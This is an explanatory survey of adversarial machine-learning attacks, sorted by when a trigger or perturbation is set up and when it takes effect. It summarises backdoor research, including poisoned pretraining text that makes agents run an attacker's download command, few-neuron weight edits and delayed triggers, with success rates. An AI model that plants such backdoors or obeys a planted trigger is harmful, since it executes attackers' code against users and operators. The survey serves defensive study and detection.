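# Backdoor, adversarial and test-time attacks: telling them apart by when the trigger or perturbation is introduced

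## When an attack is set up and when it takes effect

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect data, run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights, or parameters) until the outputs fit the data, and then use the finished model on new inputs. An attacker can interfere at any of these steps by adding bad examples to the data, editing the weights, or preparing an input that makes a sound model fail. The field of adversarial machine learning covers these attacks and the defences against them.

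Most of the literature covers two kinds of attack, backdoors and adversarial examples. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden behaviour in a model before anyone uses it. The model works normally unless an input contains a trigger (a particular pattern, word or condition), in which case it gives the output the attacker chose. To make an adversarial example, the attacker takes a finished, unmodified model and computes a perturbation, a change to an input that makes that model err and that people often fail to notice. Most perturbations are made for one input, but a universal perturbation works on most inputs.

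The test-time backdoor joined backdoors and adversarial examples in 2024 as a third kind of attack. The attacker sets up a trigger-dependent behaviour after training, without changing the training data or the weights. This attack has both a trigger, like a backdoor, and a perturbation, like an adversarial example, so attacks are now easier to classify by timing than by components. The setup time, t_set, is when the attacker puts in place what makes the harmful behaviour possible. The activation time, t_act, is when an input sets off that behaviour. The carrier is whatever the attacker writes the setup into: training data, weights, code, stored text, a sensor or a single input.

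### The stages of a model's life

The literature has several ways of dividing attacks by when they happen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses two stages. In the training stage, the attacker may control some of the data or labels, the model's parameters, or the code of the learning algorithm, and NIST classifies all of these attacks as poisoning. In the deployment stage, the model is finished, but the attacker can still feed it inputs, either to make it err (evasion, an older name for attacking with adversarial examples) or to extract private information. NIST uses the same two stages for generative models, where training includes both pre-training on scraped web data and later fine-tuning.

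Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning*, use five stages. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, set the two schemes side by side and give an example attack for each of the five:

- Pre-training: developers gather data and choose an architecture. An attacker can put poisoned records into the dataset.
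- Training: the algorithm fits the weights. Backdoor injection belongs here.
- Post-training: the model is complete but not yet installed anywhere. An attacker with access can edit its parameters.
- Deployment: the model sits on a server or device. An attacker can flip bits in its memory.
- Inference: the model answers queries. The example here is the activation of a backdoor from an earlier stage.

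Wu and colleagues match attacks to only three of the five stages, with backdoors at training, weight attacks at deployment and adversarial examples at inference. The other two stages mainly serve the defender, who can screen the data before training and inspect the model after it. NIST counts answering queries as part of deployment, while Wu and colleagues treat it as a separate stage, so the term "deployment-time attack" is unclear unless the reader knows which scheme the writer is using.

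The finer, five-stage scheme is useful for classifying attacks on the weights of a finished model because it has a stage that fits them. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which changing a single bit at inference implants a backdoor. Under NIST's definitions, this would be model poisoning, which belongs to the training stage, even if training ended months earlier.

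Neither scheme puts backdoors in a single category. Mansour Bahar and Wazan list the injection under training and the activation under inference. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses six phases, the last of which is model updates, and allows a backdoor to begin in any phase in which somebody can modify the model. That rule seems better, since an update gives an attacker as good an opportunity as the original training run.

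Six phases are too few for systems built around language models. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) list eight, including one for retrieval and memory (the documents and notes a system looks up while answering) and one for the tools it uses. They point out that the word "poisoning" no longer identifies an attack on its own, because attackers may poison pre-training data, a retrieval store, a tool description or a saved memory. A description of an attack therefore needs to record the carrier (what was poisoned) as well as the stage.

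*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) had much earlier divided attacks by whether they alter training, rather than by stage. Causative attacks alter the training process through the training data, while exploratory attacks leave training alone and target the existing learner. A follow-up, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), illustrates both with a spam filter. A causative attacker planning a spam campaign first sends innocuous messages containing the same words as the future advertisement, so that the filter learns to accept those words at its next retraining. An exploratory attacker disguises the advertisement and sends it to the current filter.

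*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) distinguishes causative attacks, which affect training data and may also involve test data, from exploratory attacks, which affect only test data. Planted backdoors are therefore causative. A test-time backdoor is exploratory, like an ordinary adversarial example, because the attacker does not interfere with learning. This older split is still a good first cut, since it separates the attacks that cleaning the training data could stop from those it could not. But it leaves out any delay between setup and effect, which test-time and planted backdoors share.

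### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can see and do. Attacker knowledge usually falls into three levels, which Vassilev and colleagues define as follows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. A grey-box attacker is anywhere in between, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or both but not the training data.

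White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to see how a system performs in the worst case. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also covers adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the system's defence.

The middle grade, grey-box, causes the most trouble because writers define it differently. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, study models that keep changing while in use. They define a grey-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and the initial weights but not the current ones. They also apply "grey-box" to attacks that have no access to the model itself and estimate what they need from many queries, which NIST would call black-box. Two "grey-box" results are comparable only if both papers specify what the attacker knew and could access.

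The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker altered or added. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that produce the attacker's intended result. A backdoor with high clean accuracy and a high ASR is hard to notice because the model performs well in ordinary testing. Su and colleagues use ASR differently, to mean the error rate on other people's clean inputs, because in their setting those people are the victims.

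### Two dates on one timeline

The notation t_set and t_act comes from *Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lu, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Lu and colleagues study multimodal models, which are language models that accept images as well as text. Such a model takes an image V and a question Q and returns an answer, M(V, Q). The attacker has three possible operations: P(D) poisons the training dataset D, A(V) adds an adversarial perturbation to the image, and T(Q) puts a trigger into the question. Lu and colleagues distinguish three attacks by which of these operations the attacker uses and when.

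- Backdoor attack: P(D) at t_set, during training, and T(Q) at t_act, in use.
- Adversarial attack: A(V) alone, in use, with t_set = t_act.
- Test-time backdoor: A(V) at t_set and T(Q) at t_act, both in use, with t_set before t_act.

An attack doesn't have to use an image for one operation and text for another. Lu and colleagues note that other backdoors put the trigger in the image, or in both the image and the question, and that adversarial attacks can also alter the question.

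For a test-time backdoor, the perturbation should ideally satisfy two conditions for every image and every question:

M(A(V), Q) = M(V, Q)

M(A(V), T(Q)) = the attacker's chosen answer

The perturbed image leaves the model's answer unchanged unless the question contains the trigger, in which case the model gives the attacker's answer. Lu and colleagues approximate both conditions by optimising one universal perturbation over a sample of image-question pairs, and they succeed in most of their settings. The attack counts as a backdoor because ordinary questions still get their usual answers. Without that condition, it would be a universal perturbation that corrupts answers whether or not the trigger is present.

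Lu and colleagues set up the attack with an image and activate it with text because, they argue, setup needs capacity and activation needs timeliness. An image has many pixels to adjust, so it can hold a complicated hidden instruction, but getting a doctored image in front of a robot at the right second is hard. Text has far less capacity, but anyone can type or speak a word at any time. An adversarial attack needs both qualities in the same input. A classic backdoor can also separate setup from activation, but it requires access to the training data.

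The equation t_set = t_act holds even if an attacker spends a week computing a perturbation before using it. That week counts as preparation, because nothing in the victim's system changes until the altered image arrives, and the image then takes effect at once.

### One camera, three attacks

Suppose a warehouse has an AI assistant that uses a fixed camera to answer staff questions, such as whether an aisle is clear. An attacker wants it to give a false answer on demand.

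An attacker can set up the attack by contributing records to the training data. Each record has an image, a question and an answer, and in some of them a certain word in the question is paired with the answer the attacker wants. The developers train on the whole dataset, and the model learns the association. Here t_set lies before or during training, and the carrier is the data and, after training, the weights. t_act comes when somebody uses the word, which may be a year later. The attacker doesn't tamper with the camera or its images.

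The person who puts a backdoor trigger into the input need not be the attacker. In the threat model of *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026), the attacker can tamper with the training examples and the fine-tuning process but cannot intervene after deployment. The triggers are ordinary words, so users supply them unknowingly. The paper's motivating example is a merchant who trains a product-search model to promote certain goods. This is hard to reconcile with NIST's remark that backdoors need control of test data. The trigger still has to appear in the input, but if the word is common enough, the attacker can rely on users to include it by chance.

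An attacker can also alter a single image, while the developers' data and the model stay clean. The attacker intercepts the picture on its way to the model and adds a perturbation computed for that model, and the assistant reports that the aisle is clear when it isn't. The attack is set up and takes effect at the same time. The assistant answers correctly on the next picture if nobody tampers with it.

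The last way is to stick a transparent film over the lens. Lu and colleagues propose this as a practical form of their attack, since the pattern on the film overlays every image the camera takes. Staff get the usual answers to their usual questions, but when someone asks a question containing the trigger word, the assistant gives the attacker's answer. Training was clean, as with the altered image, but t_set (the day the film went on) comes before t_act (the day of the question), as with the poisoned records.

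The main experiments of Lu and colleagues add perturbations digitally, to images from three question-answering datasets, rather than through a physical film. Separate evidence that a physical attack can work comes from *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019). They printed a mostly translucent sticker with a few coloured dots and put it on a real lens, which made an image classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most viewpoints and distances. Over five pairs of true and target classes, the classifier gave the attackers' label 52% of the time on average. But the optics allowed only blurry dots, without the fine pixel-level detail on which most adversarial perturbations depend. A film would also have to encode "stay silent until this word" within the same optical limits, so the digital success rates are probably an upper estimate for a film.

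The sticker, by contrast, has no trigger word. It is a universal perturbation for one class of object, so the classifier is liable to err whenever a keyboard is in view. Time may pass between applying the sticker and the first keyboard appearing, but this delay does not make it a backdoor. The sticker attacks every picture of its target class from the start, whereas the film does not affect answers about a given picture until someone adds the trigger to the question. So t_set before t_act must mean that the attack has no effect on the inputs it could corrupt until a further condition holds.

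### Three attacks under the name "test-time"

In machine learning, "test time" means the period after training, when the model processes new data. At least three different things are called test-time attacks.

The oldest meaning of "test-time attack" is evasion, which covers any attack through the inputs of a finished model. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) used the phrase for manipulated samples that evade a deployed classifier. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year retrospective on the field, pairs test-time evasion with training-time poisoning. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) also counts universal patches as evasion because they affect only the inference phase. It offers a second way to tell evasion from backdoors, which is that an adversarial perturbation usually fits one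 input while a backdoor trigger works on any. Universal patches also work across inputs, so the stage an attack affects is the more dependable criterion.

Lu and colleagues mean something narrower, a backdoor whose setup and activation both happen after training.

Other attacks poison a model that keeps learning while in use. Some models update themselves on incoming data to cope with changed conditions, such as fog obscuring traffic signs, which is called test-time adaptation. One common method, TENT, adjusts a small set of normalisation parameters to make the model more confident about each new batch of images, so anyone who can send it images can influence those parameters. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) attacked four adaptation methods this way in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*. Their attacker cannot see the model's parameters or outputs, but knows roughly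 what the training data looked like, and uses a stand-in model built from similar data to craft the poisoned samples. In one case, ten poisoned samples cut accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

The attack is set up when a poisoned sample changes the model's weights. After that, any ordinary input can produce an error without a trigger, so the attack harms predictions on other people's clean images. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, the attack is causative, even though it happens long after deployment. In 2006 they noted that a learner that trains continuously gives an adversary the chance to shape how it changes, and that gradual attacks of this sort may be hard to detect.

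Su and colleagues think the early results overstate the danger. In one earlier attack, the attacker read the model's weights in real time and used other users' images to tune the poison. Cong and colleagues injected all their poison before adaptation began. Su and colleagues limited the attacker to the initial weights, its own queries and a share of the incoming stream. The adaptation methods were then more robust than earlier papers had suggested, although Su and colleagues' attack still did more damage than previous ones. Another result from Cong and colleagues also suggests that the danger was overstated. When a tenth of the samples were poisoned, accuracy fell by 6.13 percentage points, compared with 34.37 in the ten-sample case.

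From here on, we use "test-time attack" only in Lu and colleagues' sense, for a backdoor that the attacker sets up after training without changing the training data or weights. We use "adversarial example" for evasion and "test-time poisoning" for attacks on a model that keeps learning while in use.

A convention like this is necessary because surveys mix the time an attack is set up with the time it takes effect. Abbasi and colleagues put three rather different attacks in their category for injection during inference. In the first, a generator produces a new trigger for each image, but the model had to learn to respond to such triggers in training, and the survey also lists this attack under dataset poisoning. The second combines a poisoned model with a perturbation computed at inference. The third is AnyDoor, by Lu and colleagues, and it is the only one for which t_set falls after training.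 For the other two, inference is when the trigger appears, as it is for every backdoor.

### Questions to ask of any attack

Five questions are enough to place nearly any published attack on the timeline.

- What was changed? If the honest answer is "only the input", the model is sound and the attack exploits a weakness that ordinary training left in it.
- When? The relevant date is t_set, when the change entered the system, rather than the date on which the attacker computed something or the victim noticed.
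- In which carrier? A planted document in a retrieval store and a planted record in a training set may contain the same words, but the document leaves the weights as they were and works only when the system retrieves it.
- How long does the change last? A backdoor in the weights can outlive the poisoned data that caused it. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. At the other extreme, one variant of test-time adaptation returns to the original weights before each new input, so poison from one query cannot reach the next.
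- What sets it off? The answer may be a trigger, a particular altered input, or any input at all.

In *Under the Skin* (2026), the attacker starts with a multimodal model that already has a backdoor in one modality, such as text. At inference, the attacker leaves the text unchanged and searches for a perturbation in another modality, such as the image, that activates the same backdoor. This is a backdoor attack because it depends on a behaviour that someone put into the model earlier. The perturbation acts as the trigger, although the perturbed image on its own looks just like an adversarial example.

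| Attack | What changes, and in which carrier | When (t_set) | How long it lasts | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned image-question records | Training data, then weights | Before or during training | Until someone removes the behaviour from the weights | The trigger word |
| One altered image | A single input | In use, at t_act | One query | That image |
| Film on the lens, with trigger | The sensor | In use, before t_act | Until someone takes the film off | The trigger word |
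| Sticker of Li and colleagues | The sensor | In use | Until someone takes the sticker off | Any object of the target class |
| Test-time poisoning | Weights, by way of incoming inputs | In use | Until a reset, or until later updates undo it | Any ordinary input |
| Planted document in a retrieval store | Stored text | Usually in use | Until someone deletes the document | A question that retrieves it |

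## Identifying a backdoor attack

Attackers usually put a backdoor into a model through its training data. They add a trigger to some training examples and give those examples the label they want. A dataset for an animal classifier might contain several hundred pictures of cats, horses and birds, all with the same small square in one corner and all labelled "dog". The developers train on the whole set as usual. Because the square appears in every altered picture and in no others, it is the most reliable clue to their label, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to use it. Pictures without the square still have correct labels, so the model also learns to classify those correctly. After training, the model classifies almost any picture with the square as "dog".

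Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, a survey of the field, calculate the poison rate from the number of poisoned examples, m, and the size of the training set, N:

poison rate = m / N

With 50,000 training images, a poison rate of 1% means 500 poisoned images. Some attackers alter existing images. Others add new ones, and adding 500 to the 50,000 gives a rate of 500/50,500, just under 1%. Language model researchers often count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, instead of documents. A rate of 0.1% in a corpus of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens.

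### The two-part objective

The attacker wants a model that does well on clean inputs and gives the attacker's answer on triggered ones. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, so the attacker's aim is a sum of two losses:

minimise over w: average of L(f_w(x), y) + λ × average of L(f_w(T(x)), y*)

Here f_w is the model with weights w, x is an input, y is its correct label, T(x) is the same input with the trigger added, and y* is the attacker's label. The first term is the clean loss, the second is the triggered loss, and λ sets how much the second counts relative to the first.

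An attacker who runs the training can directly choose λ, the weight on the triggered loss, while one who only supplies data can set it through the poison rate. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all N examples, of which m are poisoned and N − m are clean. Dividing that average by the clean share, (N − m)/N, gives the average clean loss plus m/(N − m) times the average triggered loss, so λ = m/(N − m). For 500 poisoned images in 50,000, λ is 500/49,500, or about 0.01.

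Such a small weight can be enough because the two terms hardly conflict. A model can learn to respond to the square without getting worse at pictures that lack it. Li and colleagues' framework also has a third term, which penalises poisoned examples that a person or program could detect. Much of the later work on backdoors is about that term.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced this attack to deep learning in *BadNets*. They were worried about outsourcing, which was common because training a large network was expensive. Many users paid a cloud service to train one or adapted a model they had downloaded. In the paper's first scenario, the user specifies the network's architecture, receives trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. The attacker must therefore reach that target on data they have never seen, while making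 the model misbehave on inputs that contain the trigger.

An attacker could create a backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the user would notice the extra parts. Gu and colleagues found that a standard network could learn both the original task and the response to the trigger within its own weights.

BadNets first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as one of the triggers. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, a network was trained to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was lit. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. Another version of the attack, which raised the label of every triggered digit by one, succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.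 The first layer of that network contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

The second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and triggers about the size of a sticky note. With each of three triggers, the network labelled more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. But one of the triggers cut accuracy on clean speed-limit signs from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this test used only one sign.

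In Gu and colleagues' second scenario, a user downloads the backdoored US network and retrains it on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, while a network retrained from a model without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor survived in a weakened form. Gu and colleagues then multiplied the weights feeding the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20, which lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract fits this strengthened backdoor, not the original. The user retrained only the last few layers and kept the earlier ones, which contained the trigger-sensitive neurons, so the experiment provides little evidence about retraining the whole network.

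Gu and colleagues described adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models, whereas a backdoor is something an attacker adds. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixed adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise a particular property of an input and treat it specially.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

The poison in BadNets is dirty-label, meaning that the attacker's label contradicts the image. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit would look suspicious to anyone inspecting the data. Later attackers made the trigger harder to see by blending a faint pattern into the image, imitating a reflection or slightly warping it. But the label was usually still wrong, so carefully checking images against labels could still expose the poison.

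Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem. The attacker starts with images that already belong to the target class, so their labels are correct. Adding a trigger alone would not be enough, because the model can already recognise the class from its ordinary features and would learn little about the trigger. Turner and colleagues, whom Li and colleagues credit with first exploring the method, therefore altered the images before adding the trigger. They used either an adversarial perturbation or a generative model to make the ordinary features less useful, so that the trigger was easier to learn. Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the trigger to an image from another class.

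An attack that puts adversarially perturbed images in the training set is a backdoor attack if an input later needs only the trigger to set off the behaviour. The attacker sets it up before training ends and activates it when the model is in use. A reader could easily mistake it for an adversarial attack, since a paper on it may spend pages on how to compute the perturbations.

### Tampered weights, training code and downloaded checkpoints

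An attacker can plant a backdoor without poisoning the training data. In their survey, Li and colleagues distinguish between users who adopt someone else's dataset, training platform or finished model. The attacker's control increases in that order, while the defender's decreases. A malicious platform can change the training procedure as well as the data, and the supplier of a finished model can also set the weights directly.

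In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed very few weights to backdoor language models that work as agents, meaning that software around the model carries out the commands it writes. They looked in the last feed-forward layer for dormant neurons, whose removal hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text. They rewrote each one's incoming weights so that it would fire only when the trigger was present, and its outgoing weights so that it would push the model towards one token of the attacker's command. A seven-token command therefore takes about seven neurons. The method calculates the new weights mostly directly, then optionally fine-tunes only those weights for a few hundred steps.

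In an agent model with 8 billion parameters, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in that layer, using 23 recorded sessions as examples. The model then produced the command in 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the benign ones. The reported rates for a 27-billion-parameter model were lower, at 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393, although the abstract calls it "equally vulnerable".

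The attacker needs write access to the weights before deployment. (Changing weights in the memory of a running system happens later, so it counts as an attack after training.) *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, so models built in-house are exposed too. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

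The edits leave evidence because they change a few weight vectors by a lot, whereas fine-tuning changes weights broadly. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, a detector without a copy of the original model flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. At those rates, if only one checkpoint in a thousand has a backdoor, nearly all the alarms would be false. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft thinks reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals.

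Some downloaded model files contain malicious code that runs when a user loads them, and incident reports may not distinguish this from a backdoor. Such code is conventional malware, since it needs no trigger in any input, whereas a backdoor in the weights does nothing on loading. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that safer file formats and scanners address the load-time danger but do not examine how the model behaves at run time. It also calls a conditional behaviour in the weights indistinguishable from any other capability until the triggering context appears. That seems too strong given Zeng and colleagues' detector, at least for backdoors made by editing a few neurons.

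A compromised model can pass its backdoor to other models. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks on pre-trained image encoders, the general-purpose networks on which developers build more specific ones. In these attacks, several classifiers built on the encoder inherit its backdoor. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead coding agents to execute an attacker's code.

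Training code can also carry a backdoor. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack whose logic is entirely in the code that comes with a model, so the attacker does not need to prepare the weights. While the victim fine-tunes the model on private data, the code looks for secrets in that data and sets up a way to extract them later with a trigger. Inspecting the downloaded weights would therefore find nothing, because the backdoor behaviour only enters the weights during the victim's own training.

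### Poisoning the web text that an agent learns from

Someone who can only publish text on the internet has none of this access. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether such a person could still plant a backdoor in an agent. The poison had to enter during pretraining, the first and longest stage, when a model learns from a huge collection of web text. It then had to survive post-training, the later stages that turn the raw model into an assistant.

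Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, at a poison rate of 0.1%. Post-training used only clean data and had three steps: supervised fine-tuning to imitate good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers about safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with automatic checking. They repeated the whole process three times for each configuration, with different random seeds. The attacker's goal was to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The command is fixed, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time.

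The paper compared two triggers. The natural trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could easily come up in work on that company's machines. The other was a rare string of characters that does not appear in ordinary text, so the attacker would have to inject it into something the agent reads.

Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of poison document. Demonstrations were transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking texts, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Declarations worked much better. With the natural trigger, the 4B model reached an ASR of 92.7% from declarations and 3.2% from demonstrations. The researchers suggest this may be because clean post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false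 belief, though they did not test this directly.

These success rates favor the attacker. Hu and colleagues drew 32 answers for each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. They argue that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. An appendix gives the single-attempt rate, which is the share of all answers that contained the command. The table shows both rates for declaration poison after all post-training, as the mean of three runs with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

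| Model | Trigger | At least one hit in 32 attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Natural | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| 1.7B | Natural | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| 0.6B | Natural | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| 4B | Rare string | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |
| 1.7B | Rare string | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
| 0.6B | Rare string | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |

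On any one attempt, the 4B agent gave the attacker's command about half the time with the natural trigger and about one time in 55 with the rare string. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, most obviously at 1.7B, so the averages are rough.

Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. For the 4B model and the natural trigger, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the problem.

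Hu and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they gave the poisoned models prompts without the trigger. After post-training, the models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. They produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to the rare-string test prompts when the trigger was removed or replaced by a neutral identifier. In the second, they gave the triggered prompts to models that had gone through the same training without poison. These models never produced the command at any size or stage, so the behaviour came from the poison. Poisoned and clean models also scored about the same on tests of general ability (58.5% and 58.3% at 4B after pretraining), so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

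The controls are weaker for the natural trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, and at least one mentions a remote setup script, so downloading and running something was already close to what the user wanted. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues excluded download and installation tasks because these might act as a trigger on their own. They report no test of the same setup requests with a different company's path. Some of the 92.7% might therefore be a response to the type of request rather than the path, and the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% reflects different tasks as well as different triggers.

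### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

A year earlier, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had challenged the habit of measuring poison as a percentage. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Half of the models trained on an amount of text proportional to their size, and the other half, all smaller models, trained on half or double that amount. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

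The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13B model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

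They left open whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training and whether more complicated behaviours, such as an agent's malicious actions, take more poisoned data to implant. Hu and colleagues partly answer both questions for models of up to 4B parameters.

In both studies, a larger model offered no protection. The three model sizes in Hu and colleagues' main experiment were trained on the same corpus at the same poison rate, and so on the same amount of poison. Attack success rose steeply with model size, whereas it had stayed level for the gibberish backdoor.

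The studies disagree on the number of documents. Hu and colleagues made five runs with 250 poisoned documents, across all three model sizes, and the attack success rate after post-training was 0% in every run, even with 32 attempts. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the success rate for the 4B model was 1.4% with 32 attempts and 0.07% with one. The main experiment, at a 0.1% poisoning rate, used roughly 500,000 documents.

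Part of this gap comes from document length. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' documents work out to about 200 tokens each, so their set of 2,500, with about 500,000 tokens, is the closer match. But even with that many poisoned tokens, the command backdoor barely worked, while the gibberish backdoor worked reliably. This is probably because producing gibberish straight after pretraining is much easier than reproducing an exact command after three further rounds of training.

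Nobody has yet shown that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays constant across model sizes for agents. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues got 0.6% at 0.6B, 20.8% at 1.7B and 0.8% at 4B, each from a single run on a corpus suited to the model's size. Their results varied too much between seeds to tell from these three runs whether the number is constant. For now, "250 documents" is a finding about simple behaviours in models that have not gone through post-training, and quoting it as the number needed to backdoor an agent would be a mistake.

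### Delayed backdoors

In all the attacks described so far, any harmful behaviour starts as soon as the model receives the trigger. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a delay between the trigger and the behaviour. Its example is a financial chatbot that gives sensible answers to a common question about a certain stock thousands of times, then starts recommending the stock on a day that suits the attacker.

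Their prototype adds a small piece of logic to the model that counts triggered inputs. If O is the count so far, the logic computes

T(O) = a / (O + 1)^b

and the attack begins in full when T(O) has fallen to a threshold c. Solving for O gives the number of triggered inputs the attacker has to wait for, (a/c)^(1/b) − 1, rounded up. With a = 250,000, b = 2 and c = 1, that is 499. (The paper lists c as 500, for which the formula gives 22. In the experiments, c seems to stand for the count itself.)

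Before the threshold, the added logic hides the trigger words from the rest of the model, so they have no effect. After it, the logic adds a large bonus to the score of the attacker's label.

Ding and colleagues tested this on BERT, an older language model, with four text-classification datasets and a threshold of 500. The attack almost never succeeded before the 500th triggered input, apart from a few cases after the 400th. From the 500th on, it succeeded between 98.7% and 100% of the time, and clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of an untampered model's. The high success rate is not very informative, because the bonus was 100 and the model's own scores normally lie between −10 and 10. The long delay is more important, because somebody who tried the right trigger a few dozen times would have concluded that the model was clean.

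The attacker must be able to alter the model's structure, for instance while someone packages it for distribution. Reloading the model resets the count to zero unless the attacker arranges otherwise. Ding and colleagues accept that close inspection may reveal the added logic. They also argue that a delay would let attackers use everyday words as triggers, but they tested only rare words.

On the timeline, t_set is the day the attacker alters the package, and t_act is when an input containing the trigger first produces the attacker's answer. The trigger may have appeared in earlier inputs. An investigator who examines the input at t_act may therefore find a phrase that users had typed hundreds of times without harm, and may wrongly rule it out as the cause.

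### Signs of a backdoor in a paper or incident report

- The attacker acts before the model goes into use. The threat model mentions a dataset, a training service, a code repository or a checkpoint. The attacker may have no access at all once the model is running, particularly if the trigger occurs naturally.
- The results come in pairs, with clean accuracy next to ASR. A poison rate is strong evidence that the attack goes through training data, but its absence proves little, because edited weights and added code have no poison rate.
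- A clean model ignores the trigger. A careful paper reports this control, as Hu and colleagues do. If an untampered model reacts to the trigger in the same way, the attacker may not have planted anything.
- The vocabulary includes "trojan", "infected model" or "sleeper agent". The word "poisoning" alone does not settle the matter.
- In an incident, the failure follows the model. A copy of the same checkpoint and its code, installed on another machine, fails on the same trigger, and the developer's original release does not. A copy that behaves well is weaker evidence, since a delayed backdoor may have started counting again from zero.

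## Identifying an adversarial attack

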